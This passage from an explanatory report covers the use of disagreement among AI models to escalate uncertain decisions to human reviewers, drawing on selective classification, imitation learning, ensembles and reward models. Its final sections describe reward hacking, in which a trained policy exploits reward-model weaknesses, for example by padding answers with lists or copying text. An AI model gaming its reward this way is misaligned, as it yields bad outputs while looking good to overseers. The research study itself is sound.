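El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other strategy with a zero-error guarantee can answer more cases. If two remaining rules disagree on a case, the records are consistent with both, so either answer could be wrong. To guarantee zero error, the insurer must therefore escalate every case on which the remaining rules disagree.

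### The cost in escalations

The number of escalations depends on how many rules the insurer has to consider. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with *N* candidate rules and *m* labelled examples, the escalation rate is at most

(0.69 × N + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where δ is the probability that an unlucky sample breaks the bound. With 24 possible cutoffs, 1,000 labelled claims and δ at 5%, this gives about 2%. With 1,000 candidate rules it gives about 70%. Ordinary learning, which tolerates some errors, needs data only in proportion to the logarithm of N.

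Some sets of rules do require this much review. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 policies is void and that all claims on the others are payable. Any policy could be the void one, so there are 1,000 candidate rules. Finding that a claim on a new policy is payable eliminates only one of them. Until a reviewer finds the void policy, every claim on an unchecked policy must go to review, because one remaining rule would refuse it. El-Yaniv and Wiener used a set of rules like this to show that their bound cannot be much improved in general.

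With infinitely many rules, the strategy may never answer anything. In an example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, each rule separates two kinds of case with a straight line, and the cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the line passing between them. However many labelled points the strategy has, some line that fits them all can still cut off any new point on either arc, so the escalation rate stays at 100%. This is a worst case. They also showed that if the cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, the strategy can answer a guaranteed share of them once it has enough data.

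*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes the same trade-off for cases that arrive one at a time. The strategy never errs, so it is judged only by how often it declines to answer. This rate can be guaranteed to fall towards zero, whatever the mix of cases, only if the set of rules has a finite *star number*. The star number is roughly the largest number of cases that could each be the lone exception to some rule. It is small for a single cutoff and large for the void policy. An insurer whose rules have many rare exceptions should therefore expect either a long period of escalation or some unanimous errors.

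A practical committee also contains only a few of the rules that fit the records. Suppose 1% of those rules, including the correct one, would refuse a certain claim and the other 99% would wrongly pay it. The full set would disagree and escalate the claim, but five rules drawn at random would all agree to pay it 95% of the time.

If no candidate rule is correct, the guarantee weakens further. *Agnostic Selective Classification*, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, shows that a system that may decline to answer can match the best rule in its set on the cases it answers, which means it also repeats that rule's errors on those cases. Finding the rules that must agree is also computationally hard in this setting. Later work extended the approach, but *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) notes that one such guarantee covers only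 problems whose best possible classifier is in the set, and calls this "a fairly strong assumption in itself".

### Imitating a person and asking for help

El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy eliminates a rule after a single conflict, which does not work if the person who supplies the labels sometimes decides similar cases differently. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, developed a version for this situation. Their *imitator* is an AI system that learns to act as a particular person, the *demonstrator*, would. At each step it either acts or hands the decision to the demonstrator. The imitator's actions may change what happens next, and the environment never resets, so an early mistake can have lasting effects.

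The imitator starts with a set of models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight. After each of the demonstrator's decisions, it raises the weights of the models that predicted the decision well and lowers the others. It then considers only the leading models. A model is in this group if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.

The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

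The five models from the previous section illustrate the rule. On claim A, they all gave 56% to full payment and 22% to each of the other two answers. The lowest probabilities for the three answers therefore add up to 100%, and the imitator never asks. Asking is unnecessary because all the models predict that the demonstrator would also choose unpredictably on such a claim. On claim B, three models confidently favoured full payment, one favoured part payment and one favoured refusal. The lowest probability for each answer was 5%. These add up to 15%, so the imitator acts 15% of the time and asks 85% of the time.

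Cohen and colleagues proved that the correct model, which starts with weight *w*, has a probability of at least 1 − α/w of always staying in the leading group. If it does stay, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator also becomes less likely to ask for help over time. The guarantee is that the imitator will resemble the demonstrator, so it will copy any mistakes the demonstrator usually makes.

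They tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants recommendations with a particular random mix of four features, such as a Michelin star, and leaves once the mix is clearly wrong. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so the agent handled roughly 4% of the recommendations.

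The proven limits are much looser than this result. The proof limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and the limit grows with 1/α³. With the experiment's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights for all the models, the limit would be about 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help an organisation plan how many reviewers it needs. A larger α would lower the limit but make the correct model more likely to drop out of the leading group.

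Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The set of models must include the correct one, and somebody must choose α without knowing that model's starting weight. They accept that the first condition is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. They suggest that the imitator may still be safe if the closest available model gives bad events a low probability, but they have not proved this.

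A committee of commercial language models gives an insurer even less to rely on, because nobody assembled it to include every plausible rule. Under the theorems, unanimity would be safe if the committee included a member that followed the correct rule, but adding models from more suppliers does not establish that it includes one.

### Does the disagreement rate equal the error rate?

In some experiments, disagreement has measured error more accurately than these bounds suggest. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed in 2020 that two networks of the same design, trained on separate data, disagree on new cases about as often as each one errs. Jiang and colleagues found that this nearly holds even when both networks train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the examples.

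In one test, image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. When the classifiers also trained on different data, the average error rate was 33.6% and they disagreed on 34.8% of images. Based on the error rates alone, the disagreement rate could have been anywhere from 0% to about 67%.

An accurate estimate of the number of errors does not show which decisions are wrong. Suppose two systems make yes-or-no decisions with the same error rate e, and the second repeats a share q of the first's errors. They then disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − q). If this rate equals e, the second system repeats exactly half of the first's errors, and escalating every disagreement catches the other half, a recall of 50%. With more than two possible answers, the second system repeats at most half. Nakkiran and Bansal also found that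 disagreement is higher than error on many inputs and lower on many others, and that these differences roughly cancel in the total.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match through *calibration*. They consider the set of networks produced by training the same network many times with different random choices. The set is calibrated if, among all cases where a given share of the networks chooses an answer, that answer is right in that same share of cases. For example, among claims that 80% of the networks would pay, paying should be right for 80%.

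Two randomly chosen networks disagree on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of these claims. If the set is calibrated, payment is right on 80% of the claims, where 20% of the networks wrongly refuse, and refusal is right on the other 20%, where 80% of the networks wrongly pay. The error rate is therefore also 32%. But if payment is right on only half the claims, the error rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%, while the disagreement rate is still 32%.

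Perfect calibration makes the disagreement rate equal the error rate, but it also requires every answer that all the networks share to be right. It therefore rules out unanimous errors, which escalation cannot catch. Real sets of networks are only approximately calibrated, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain when to expect good calibration.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the theorem explains little, because calibration is such a strong condition that the result follows almost immediately. The disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the networks' combined predictions, and under calibration that implied rate equals the actual error rate. As Jiang and colleagues also note, the theorem applies equally to one calibrated model whose answers are drawn at random from its own probabilities. It therefore gives no reason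 to prefer a second model to the delegate's own confidence.

Kirsch and Gal mainly object that the method is circular. It is appealing because it estimates error without labels, but checking calibration on new data requires labels. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new cases resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption on 25 image classifiers. Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on images like those in the training set, and was worse overall on a dataset that included images from another source. Jiang and colleagues' own tests on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches gave mixed results. When networks had first been trained on a large general image collection, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of training and test style. It did not match error when networks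 trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches classified photographs.

Kirsch and Gal found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, even as calibration worsened. They regard this as a real pattern that calibration does not explain. An insurer could use disagreement to rank batches of claims by likely error, but would need labels to turn the ranking into error rates. Since checking calibration also requires labels, they conclude that one might as well use the labels to measure error directly.

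## How well does disagreement flag wrong answers in tests?

In tests on cases with known answers, disagreement can easily beat random selection at flagging errors. Beating the delegate's own confidence is harder. If low confidence already picks out the same errors, the insurer gains nothing by paying for critics.

### Two image classifiers

In the image test by Fridman and colleagues, the delegate was ResNet-50 and the critic was VGG-16, both well-known neural networks at the time. Each chose one of 1,000 labels for every one of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, where the correct labels are known.

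The networks disagreed on 11,645 images, the 23.3% that went to the human. The precision was 62.4% and the recall 57.6%. Out of every 1,000 images, the human would receive 233, of which ResNet-50 had labelled 145 wrongly and 88 correctly. Another 107 wrong labels would go unreviewed.

Random selection would leave 193 wrong answers, and a perfect rule that sent the same number of images would leave 19. Disagreement falls about halfway between the two, with an AUROC of about 0.73.

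Fridman and colleagues claim that disagreement between two systems is enough to "arbitrarily improve the accuracy" of decisions if a human supervises the disagreements. Their result does not support this, because the errors that remain, on 10.7% of images, are ones where both networks give the same wrong answer, so the human never sees them. A finer disagreement score based on the networks' probabilities would allow more images to be sent to the human and catch more errors, but the error rate is certain to reach zero only if the human reviews every image, which makes the second network unnecessary.

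The 10.7% is also higher than it would be if the two models' errors were independent. VGG-16 was wrong on 29.0% of images and ResNet-50 on 25.2%, so with independent errors both would have been wrong on 7.3% of images, and they would have chosen the same wrong label on even fewer.

The test also used a looser standard, counting ResNet-50 as right if the correct label was among its five most probable. By that standard, escalation reduced the error rate from 8.0% to 2.8%, compared with 6.2% for random selection. Recall rose to 64.6%, but precision fell to 22.2%, because ResNet-50 often had the right label among its five even when its first choice differed from VGG-16's. The human would still review 233 images per 1,000 but find only about 52 errors.

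Fridman and colleagues did not test their assumption that humans make no mistakes, and images on which two networks disagree may be difficult for people too. They also did not compare disagreement with ResNet-50's own confidence. The test therefore shows that disagreement selects images much better than chance, but not that a second network was necessary.

### Predicting when a driver takes over

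The driving test used recordings from 16 Tesla cars, covering 420 hours with Autopilot in control and 6,500 *disengagements*, in which either the driver or Autopilot ended automatic steering. Fridman and colleagues treated every disengagement as a situation a human handled better.

The researchers chose an alert threshold that corresponds to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees between the two systems' steering angles. They then tested how well this threshold separated driving near a disengagement (from five seconds before to one second after) from all other driving.

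The main result is 90.4%, which the paper describes in two ways. According to the abstract, the system predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging, which would be a recall. The body of the paper instead reports 90.4% accuracy at telling the two kinds of driving apart, and describes no such labelling. That accuracy is 100% minus 9.6%, the average of the error rates for missed disengagements and false alarms. Recall would also be 90.4% only if both error rates were 9.6%.

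The accuracy also comes from a test with equal amounts of both kinds of driving. Disengagements are rare on the road. If their six-second periods do not overlap, 6,500 of them take up 39,000 of the 1,512,000 seconds in the recordings, or 2.6%. The table applies an error rate of 9.6% to both kinds of driving at their real frequencies.

| | Near a disengagement | Other driving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
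| Seconds of driving | 39,000 | 1,473,000 | 1,512,000 |
| Seconds with an alert | 35,300 | 141,400 | 176,700 |

Only 35,300 of the 176,700 seconds with an alert are near a disengagement, a precision of 20%. The warning would be on for about seven minutes of every hour.

Precision depends on how the 9.6% mean error rate divides between false alarms and misses, which the paper does not report. If the rates were 5% for false alarms and 14.2% for misses, the mean would be the same but precision would rise to 31%. With those rates swapped, it would fall to 15%. All of these figures are far better than the 2.6% that random alerts would achieve. Whether drivers would keep paying attention to such a warning depends on how much false alarms disrupt them, which a later section discusses.

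A disengagement is also an imperfect sign of an error. Drivers may take over because they want to leave the motorway, and they may fail to take over when Autopilot is making a mistake. Part of each six-second period falls after the disengagement, when the driver may already be steering, so a gap between the recorded angle and the critic's may show that the driver has already taken over.

The critic learned to steer from recordings of Autopilot, so it would tend to copy any mistake that Autopilot makes regularly. The comparison would therefore work best when Autopilot departs from its usual behaviour.

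Fridman and colleagues could not compare disagreement with Autopilot's own confidence, because they had no access to it. They reported that the in-car version seemed to warn the driver of several difficult situations during an evening rush hour, but they did not measure its performance there.

### Choosing questions for reward models

Researchers have also used disagreement to choose which questions to ask people when training reward models. They judged success by how much the answers improved the model.

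In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the behaviour they preferred. Several reward models, usually three, each learned to predict these choices from a different random sample of them. Using a method called query by committee, the software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent people those on which the reward models' predictions had the highest variance.

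Christiano and colleagues tested whether selecting pairs by disagreement helped by repeating the training with randomly chosen pairs. For this comparison, they replaced the human choices with simulated ones based on the true score in each task. They report that selection by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They call the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be to the system before asking for it.

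Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say the same results show an improvement on about three-quarters of the tasks. They hoped for a similar gain with language models because human judgments of text are expensive. They estimated that one person working full-time would need more than four years to make 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each.

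The ensemble consisted of several copies of one pre-trained language model. Each copy started with a new final layer of random weights and learned from a different random half of the human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The software repeatedly drew 16 pairs of summaries and requested the human choice for one pair, until it had 4,096 choices.

Requesting the pair on which the ensemble disagreed most did not produce a significantly more accurate reward model than requesting a random pair, and neither did requesting the pair on which the model was least confident.

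Choosing pairs by disagreement may fail to help even if disagreement predicts error well, since all the pairs might be about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore measured the link between disagreement and error directly. They trained one reward model on the full set of human choices and used it in place of people, so they knew the exact probability of every choice. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and measured how far the ensembles' predictions were from those probabilities.

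The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving calculate that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. If disagreement and error followed a joint bell-shaped distribution with a rank correlation of 0.36, human review of the 10% of cases with the most disagreement would catch about a quarter of the 10% with the largest errors, compared with a tenth of them if the reviewed cases were chosen at random.

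Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model. They suggest that several separately pre-trained models, even smaller ones, might estimate uncertainty better. An insurer that produces critics cheaply by fine-tuning one model several times may have the same problem.

The task may have contributed too. People often differ over which summary is better, and the largest reward model, trained on all the data, matched their choices only about 65% of the time. Models that correctly predict such a split would agree with each other and still often be wrong, as with the biased coin described earlier. This does not explain the weak correlation, though, because the direct test measured error against the exact probabilities. Gleave and Irving studied only summaries and warn that results may be better on other language tasks.

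### Cross-model perplexity

The MMLU result by Gorbett and Jana described earlier used a score called *cross-model perplexity*. It is calculated from the probabilities that the critic assigns to each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the delegate's answer.

The critic reads the question followed by the delegate's answer. If the critic gives the answer's *T* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, the score is

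(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T).

The score is 1 if the critic gives every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less probable. It is about 1.2 for a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and 10 for one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. The exponent adjusts for length, since a long answer would otherwise look improbable just because it has more tokens.

On the MMLU exam questions, the AUROC of 0.73 is an average over 15 pairs of models. Cross-model perplexity did better than the delegate's own uncertainty in 12 of them. The gain was largest when OLMo-7B was the delegate and Qwen-7B the critic. OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than chance at detecting its errors, with an AUROC of 0.50, while cross-model perplexity reached 0.90.

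Gorbett and Jana also grouped the questions by which of two models answered correctly, with OLMo as delegate and Llama-3-8B as critic. When only the delegate was wrong, cross-model perplexity was about nine times its average across the other three cases (both right, both wrong, and only the critic wrong). The delegate's own uncertainty hardly varied among the four cases. Cross-model perplexity therefore detects the delegate's confident errors when the critic does not share them.

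Trivia questions gave the opposite result. The delegate's own uncertainty did better than disagreement in 17 of 29 comparisons, some with a supporting text and some without, and in 11 of the 12 where the two models were about the same size. In the worst case for disagreement, Mistral-7B's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85 on questions with a text, while cross-model perplexity with Qwen-7B as critic scored 0.42, which is worse than chance.

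Gorbett and Jana offer two explanations. Models of similar size may lack the same facts, so the critic does not give the wrong answer a low probability. The critic may also give a right answer a low probability because the delegate worded it differently than the critic would. An insurer's critic could raise this kind of false alarm if the delegate wrote "refused" where the critic would have written "declined".

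A related score, cross-model entropy, avoids some of this problem. It measures how uncertain the critic is at each position in the answer, regardless of which token the delegate wrote there. On trivia questions that came with a text, it had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for cross-model perplexity and 0.73 for the delegate's own uncertainty.

### Comparing final answers

A simpler score has the critic answer the question too and checks whether its answer matches the delegate's. Gorbett and Jana compared this score with cross-model perplexity and with two measures that use only the delegate: the entropy of its token probabilities, which is the uncertainty measure used above, and semantic entropy, calculated from ten samples. The table shows average AUROCs for pairs in which the critic was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the delegate. Excluding the closer pairs raises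 the MMLU average for cross-model perplexity from 0.73 to 0.75.

| Questions | Delegate's token entropy | Delegate's semantic entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Different final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Trivia, with a text | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Trivia, without a text | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K school mathematics | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

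Comparing final answers did at least as well as cross-model perplexity on every set of questions, and far better in mathematics. But it takes more computation, because the critic has to write a full answer, which in mathematics includes its working. Cross-model perplexity takes only one quick pass over the delegate's text.

Much of the 0.90 AUROC in mathematics probably comes from using a critic that is better than the delegate. In one pair, the delegate Llama-1B solved 37% of the problems and the critic Qwen-7B solved 90%. When the critic is nearly always right, a different answer usually means that the delegate is wrong, and the AUROC for this pair was 0.985. But an organisation with such a critic would do better to use it as the delegate.

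Pairs with similar accuracy are more relevant to an insurer that already uses the best model it can get. OLMo-7B solved 84% of the problems, not far behind Qwen-7B. With Qwen as critic, comparing final answers detected OLMo's errors with an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.75 for OLMo's token entropy and 0.88 for its semantic entropy. With Mistral-7B (54% solved) as the delegate and Llama-3-8B (61%) as the critic, comparing answers scored 0.82, against 0.66 for token entropy and 0.83 for semantic entropy. In both pairs, using a second model was much better than using the delegate's token probabilities, but little or no better than measuring semantic entropy by asking the delegate ten times.

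Gorbett and Jana also asked the critic directly whether the delegate's answer was correct. The average AUROC was 0.51 to 0.53 on the exam and trivia questions and 0.60 in mathematics. These small models were therefore poor at judging answers directly, even where comparing their own answers with the delegate's worked well. Larger models may be better judges. Every critic was at least as accurate as its delegate, so the results do not show how well the scores work when the delegate is the stronger model.

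### Using disagreement and self-consistency together

An insurer can use both signals. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement improves on *self-consistency*, which is how closely one model's repeated answers agree in meaning. They used five open models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and took 100 prompts from each of ten sets of tasks, including trivia, mathematics, translation and summaries. Each model took a turn as the delegate, and a larger language model judged whether its answers were correct.

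Hamidieh and colleagues' method gives every pair of answers a similarity score, which is 1 if the two have the same meaning. Suppose the delegate's answers have an average similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.4 to the other models' answers. The delegate's inconsistency is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and its difference from the other models is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Hamidieh and colleagues subtract the first from the second and call the result, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, epistemic uncertainty.

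They call the 0.6 total uncertainty and describe it as the sum of the other two. But it is also the average difference between the delegate's answers and the committee's, so it is closer to an ordinary disagreement score than the 0.5 is.

Across all models and tasks, the total had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for the delegate's inconsistency alone. Both scores used ten answers per question, with all ten coming from the delegate for the inconsistency score and two from each of the five models for the total. The total did better in at least 40 of the 50 combinations of model and task.

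The epistemic score did worse than the delegate's inconsistency in more than half of the combinations. Subtracting the inconsistency discards useful evidence, since a model that gives a different answer each time is often wrong. An insurer that wants to catch errors should therefore leave the inconsistency in the score, even if it also wants to know which disagreements come from a lack of knowledge.

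The epistemic score was most useful where the delegate was most consistent. Among the 5% of cases with the most consistent answers, the score was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier methods save computation by running a second model only when the first model's answers seem uncertain. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this leaves out the confident errors a second model is most likely to reveal.

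The effect on a review queue is modest. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the five models were right on about 63% of answers. If the 20% of answers with the highest scores went to a human, accuracy on the rest would be 66.2% using the delegate's inconsistency and 69.2% using the total. The human would receive about 26% and 33% of the wrong answers, respectively, compared with 20% under random selection. On TriviaQA, the same calculation gives about 40% and 43%. With only 100 prompts per task, the smaller difference, on TriviaQA, could easily be due to chance.

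Hamidieh and colleagues also compared the total with 15 scores that use only the delegate, with Mistral-7B as the delegate on eight of the tasks. The total had the highest average AUROC, 0.72, and the best alternative averaged 0.64. But on four of the eight tasks, at least one alternative did better. In mathematics, SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies among one model's samples, reached 0.77, compared with 0.61 for the total.

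The value of disagreement also depended on the task. The epistemic score worked best where the models tended to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.72 across tasks. On such tasks, the right answers match and the wrong ones usually vary. The score worked poorly on news summaries because two good summaries may have little in common.

Disagreement could also wrongly flag the best model's correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five in mathematics, at 69%, but its epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.35, meaning it usually differed more from the committee when it was right. Using the total instead of inconsistency alone lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that less reliable critics may cause such drops. Weaker critics are not always harmful, however. With Mistral-7B as the delegate, adding a single critic less than half its size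 still flagged errors better than the delegate's inconsistency alone.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the AUROC rose from 0.59 with the model's inconsistency to 0.70 with the total. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to chance, so catching most of its errors would have required escalating most of its answers. Both models are several generations old. Current models may make fewer errors on such questions, but that would not show whether disagreement reveals the errors that remain.

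The language-model experiments by Gorbett and Jana and by Hamidieh and colleagues all scored a single answer to a single prompt, but an AI agent that handles a whole claim may search records, write to the customer and issue a payment. Two agents could take different steps and both handle the claim correctly, so comparing their steps would raise false alarms. Comparing only the final payments would avoid these false alarms but miss a harmful step along the way, such as sending one customer's records to another.

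## Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar situations?

Human review matters most for claims unlike those the models learned from, because the models' past accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will judge such claims. Deep ensembles are supposed to help identify these claims, since their members should agree on familiar claims and disagree on unfamiliar ones. But they will do so only if the members have learned different rules.

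### Many rules fit the same records

Suppose every customer in the insurer's records whose flight was cancelled attached a letter from the airline, and no other customer did. A model could learn to pay when the airline cancelled the flight, or to pay when there is a letter. Both rules decide every past claim correctly. Then a volcanic ash cloud grounds thousands of flights, and the airlines are too busy to send letters. A model using the first rule would pay these claims and a model using the second would refuse them, so a committee containing both would disagree and the claims would go to a person.

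Data that fit several rules in this way are *underspecified*, a problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) brought to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Testing the rules on more claims from the same period does not distinguish them, because they agree on those claims too.

But if every model has learned to look for the letter, the committee unanimously refuses the ash cloud claims. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is likely. The usual training methods have a *simplicity bias*, meaning they tend to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the answer and ignore the others. In one of the paper's tests, every handwritten 1 in the training data was pink, every 5 was orange, and each other digit had its own colour. When the digits were then coloured at random, the model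 got 12.3% of them right, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A second model with the same bias would also read a pink 5 as a 1.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give a medical example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to rely on the drain and then do worse on patients who have not yet been treated. A committee of such classifiers could agree that an untreated patient is healthy.

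### Ensembles on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested how well ensembles perform on changed data. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They degraded both sets of test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths.

The main measure was the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For example, a classifier that is 90% confident on a set of images but gets 70% of them right has a gap of 20 percentage points. The table compares a single network, the same kind of network with its confidence adjusted to match its accuracy on familiar images, and an ensemble of ten networks. The upper quartile is the gap that a quarter of the corrupted versions exceeded.

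| Gap in percentage points | Single network | Adjusted network | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Adjusting one network's confidence worked well for mild changes but much less well for severe ones. The ensemble's confidence stayed closer to its accuracy, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. But for every method, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the amount of corruption.

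These figures describe the confidence of the ensemble's mean prediction, which falls when the members disagree but also when each member is unsure. They therefore do not show that disagreement caused the improvement.

Ensembles did less well when the right answer was not among the options. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from genetic sequences, then tested them on a mix of those classes and 60 others. The ensemble did better than the other methods, but even where it was at least 90% confident, more than a third of its answers were wrong. A rule that sent only cases below 90% confidence to human review would have missed those errors.

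### Ensembles and larger single models

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) separated each member's own uncertainty from the disagreement among members, as the entropy formula did for claims A and B. They measured uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of a prediction's squared probabilities, and disagreement as the variance of the members' predictions.

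If disagreement were a sign of unfamiliarity separate from the ensemble members' own uncertainty, it would be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones with the same uncertainty. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images included corrupted versions of the test images and new photographs of the same classes from other collections.

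Disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar images, as expected. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the networks were equally uncertain, the difference shrank to at most a few percentage points and was often not statistically significant. Disagreement had risen because the new data contained more images on which each network was uncertain.

For an insurer with an ensemble of this kind, disagreement would therefore add little to the members' own uncertainty as a sign that a claim is unfamiliar. Disagreement could still help identify errors, as it did when Hamidieh and colleagues compared language models from different developers. Abe and colleagues' result concerns networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples.

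Abe and colleagues also asked whether one larger network could replace an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four small networks with a single larger network that performed equally well overall. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network improved on one small network. These improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones, about as high as between two equally good ensembles. They conclude that disagreement mostly marks the cases on which a larger model would do better. If so, it would make sense to try a larger model on a split decision before sending it to a reviewer.

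Ovadia and colleagues had found, in contrast, that doubling the width of their networks did not improve calibration under medium or severe corruption. The two findings are compatible because the wider networks were not more accurate on those images either, whereas Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single models that performed equally well. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a single model can be hard to train, and they still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions. They warn against assuming that disagreement will measure uncertainty reliably when nobody knows the right answers.

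This evidence is limited because all the unfamiliar images still belonged to one of the original classes, so the tests do not cover the equivalent of a wholly new kind of claim. The weakness also seems to come from how ensembles are made rather than from disagreement itself. A few networks trained in the same way are a poor sample of all the rules that fit the training data. In a case simple enough to calculate the full probability distribution over models, Abe and colleagues found that disagreement did rise on unfamiliar data, even after they allowed for the uncertainty in the data.

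### Twenty-five reward models

Training a language model can create unfamiliar cases for the reward model that scores its outputs. The language model, called the *policy*, learns to produce outputs with higher scores, and its outputs gradually become less like the ones people judged to train the reward model. If the reward model has a weakness, the policy can exploit it to get high scores for bad outputs, which is called *reward hacking*.

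In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied whether several reward models would disagree about such outputs. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each model saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned each of the five as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

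The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they matched human choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 points.

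The models differed much more when choosing among new outputs. In *best-of-n*, a policy writes *n* candidate answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same Reddit summary.

| Candidates | Same pretraining | Different pretraining | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

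Agreement would fall with more candidates in any case, so the two middle columns are more useful to compare. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, but they also made more of the same mistakes. With 64 candidates, the reward model that picked the summaries gave them an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Picking the highest score favours summaries that the model overrates, and models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same ones.

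As Eisenstein and colleagues trained the policy, the reward models also agreed less about how to rank its outputs. This was especially true when the models had different pretraining and the penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point was weak. Tracking average disagreement would therefore give a developer some warning that the policy was moving toward unfamiliar outputs.

Combining reward models helped Eisenstein and colleagues choose better Reddit summaries. They used a larger reward model to judge whether each chosen summary was better than the policy's original one. When a single reward model chose from 64 candidates, its choice was better 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% when the models had the same pretraining and 90.0% when their pretraining differed.

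Most of this gain came from averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, so that a summary lost points when the models disagreed about it. When the models had different pretraining, this gave 89.5%, slightly below the plain average. With the smallest models, it did better than the plain average, at 73.1% against 72.1%.

These figures may be too favorable, because the judge learned from the same human choices as the models it judged and could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking in the trained policies when they used a separate language model as the judge. Neither evaluation used human judges.

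Some undesirable behaviors persisted even with an ensemble of five differently pretrained models. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data, but their share rose to about half for the assistant policy trained on the ensemble and for three of the five policies trained on its individual members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but the summaries less useful.

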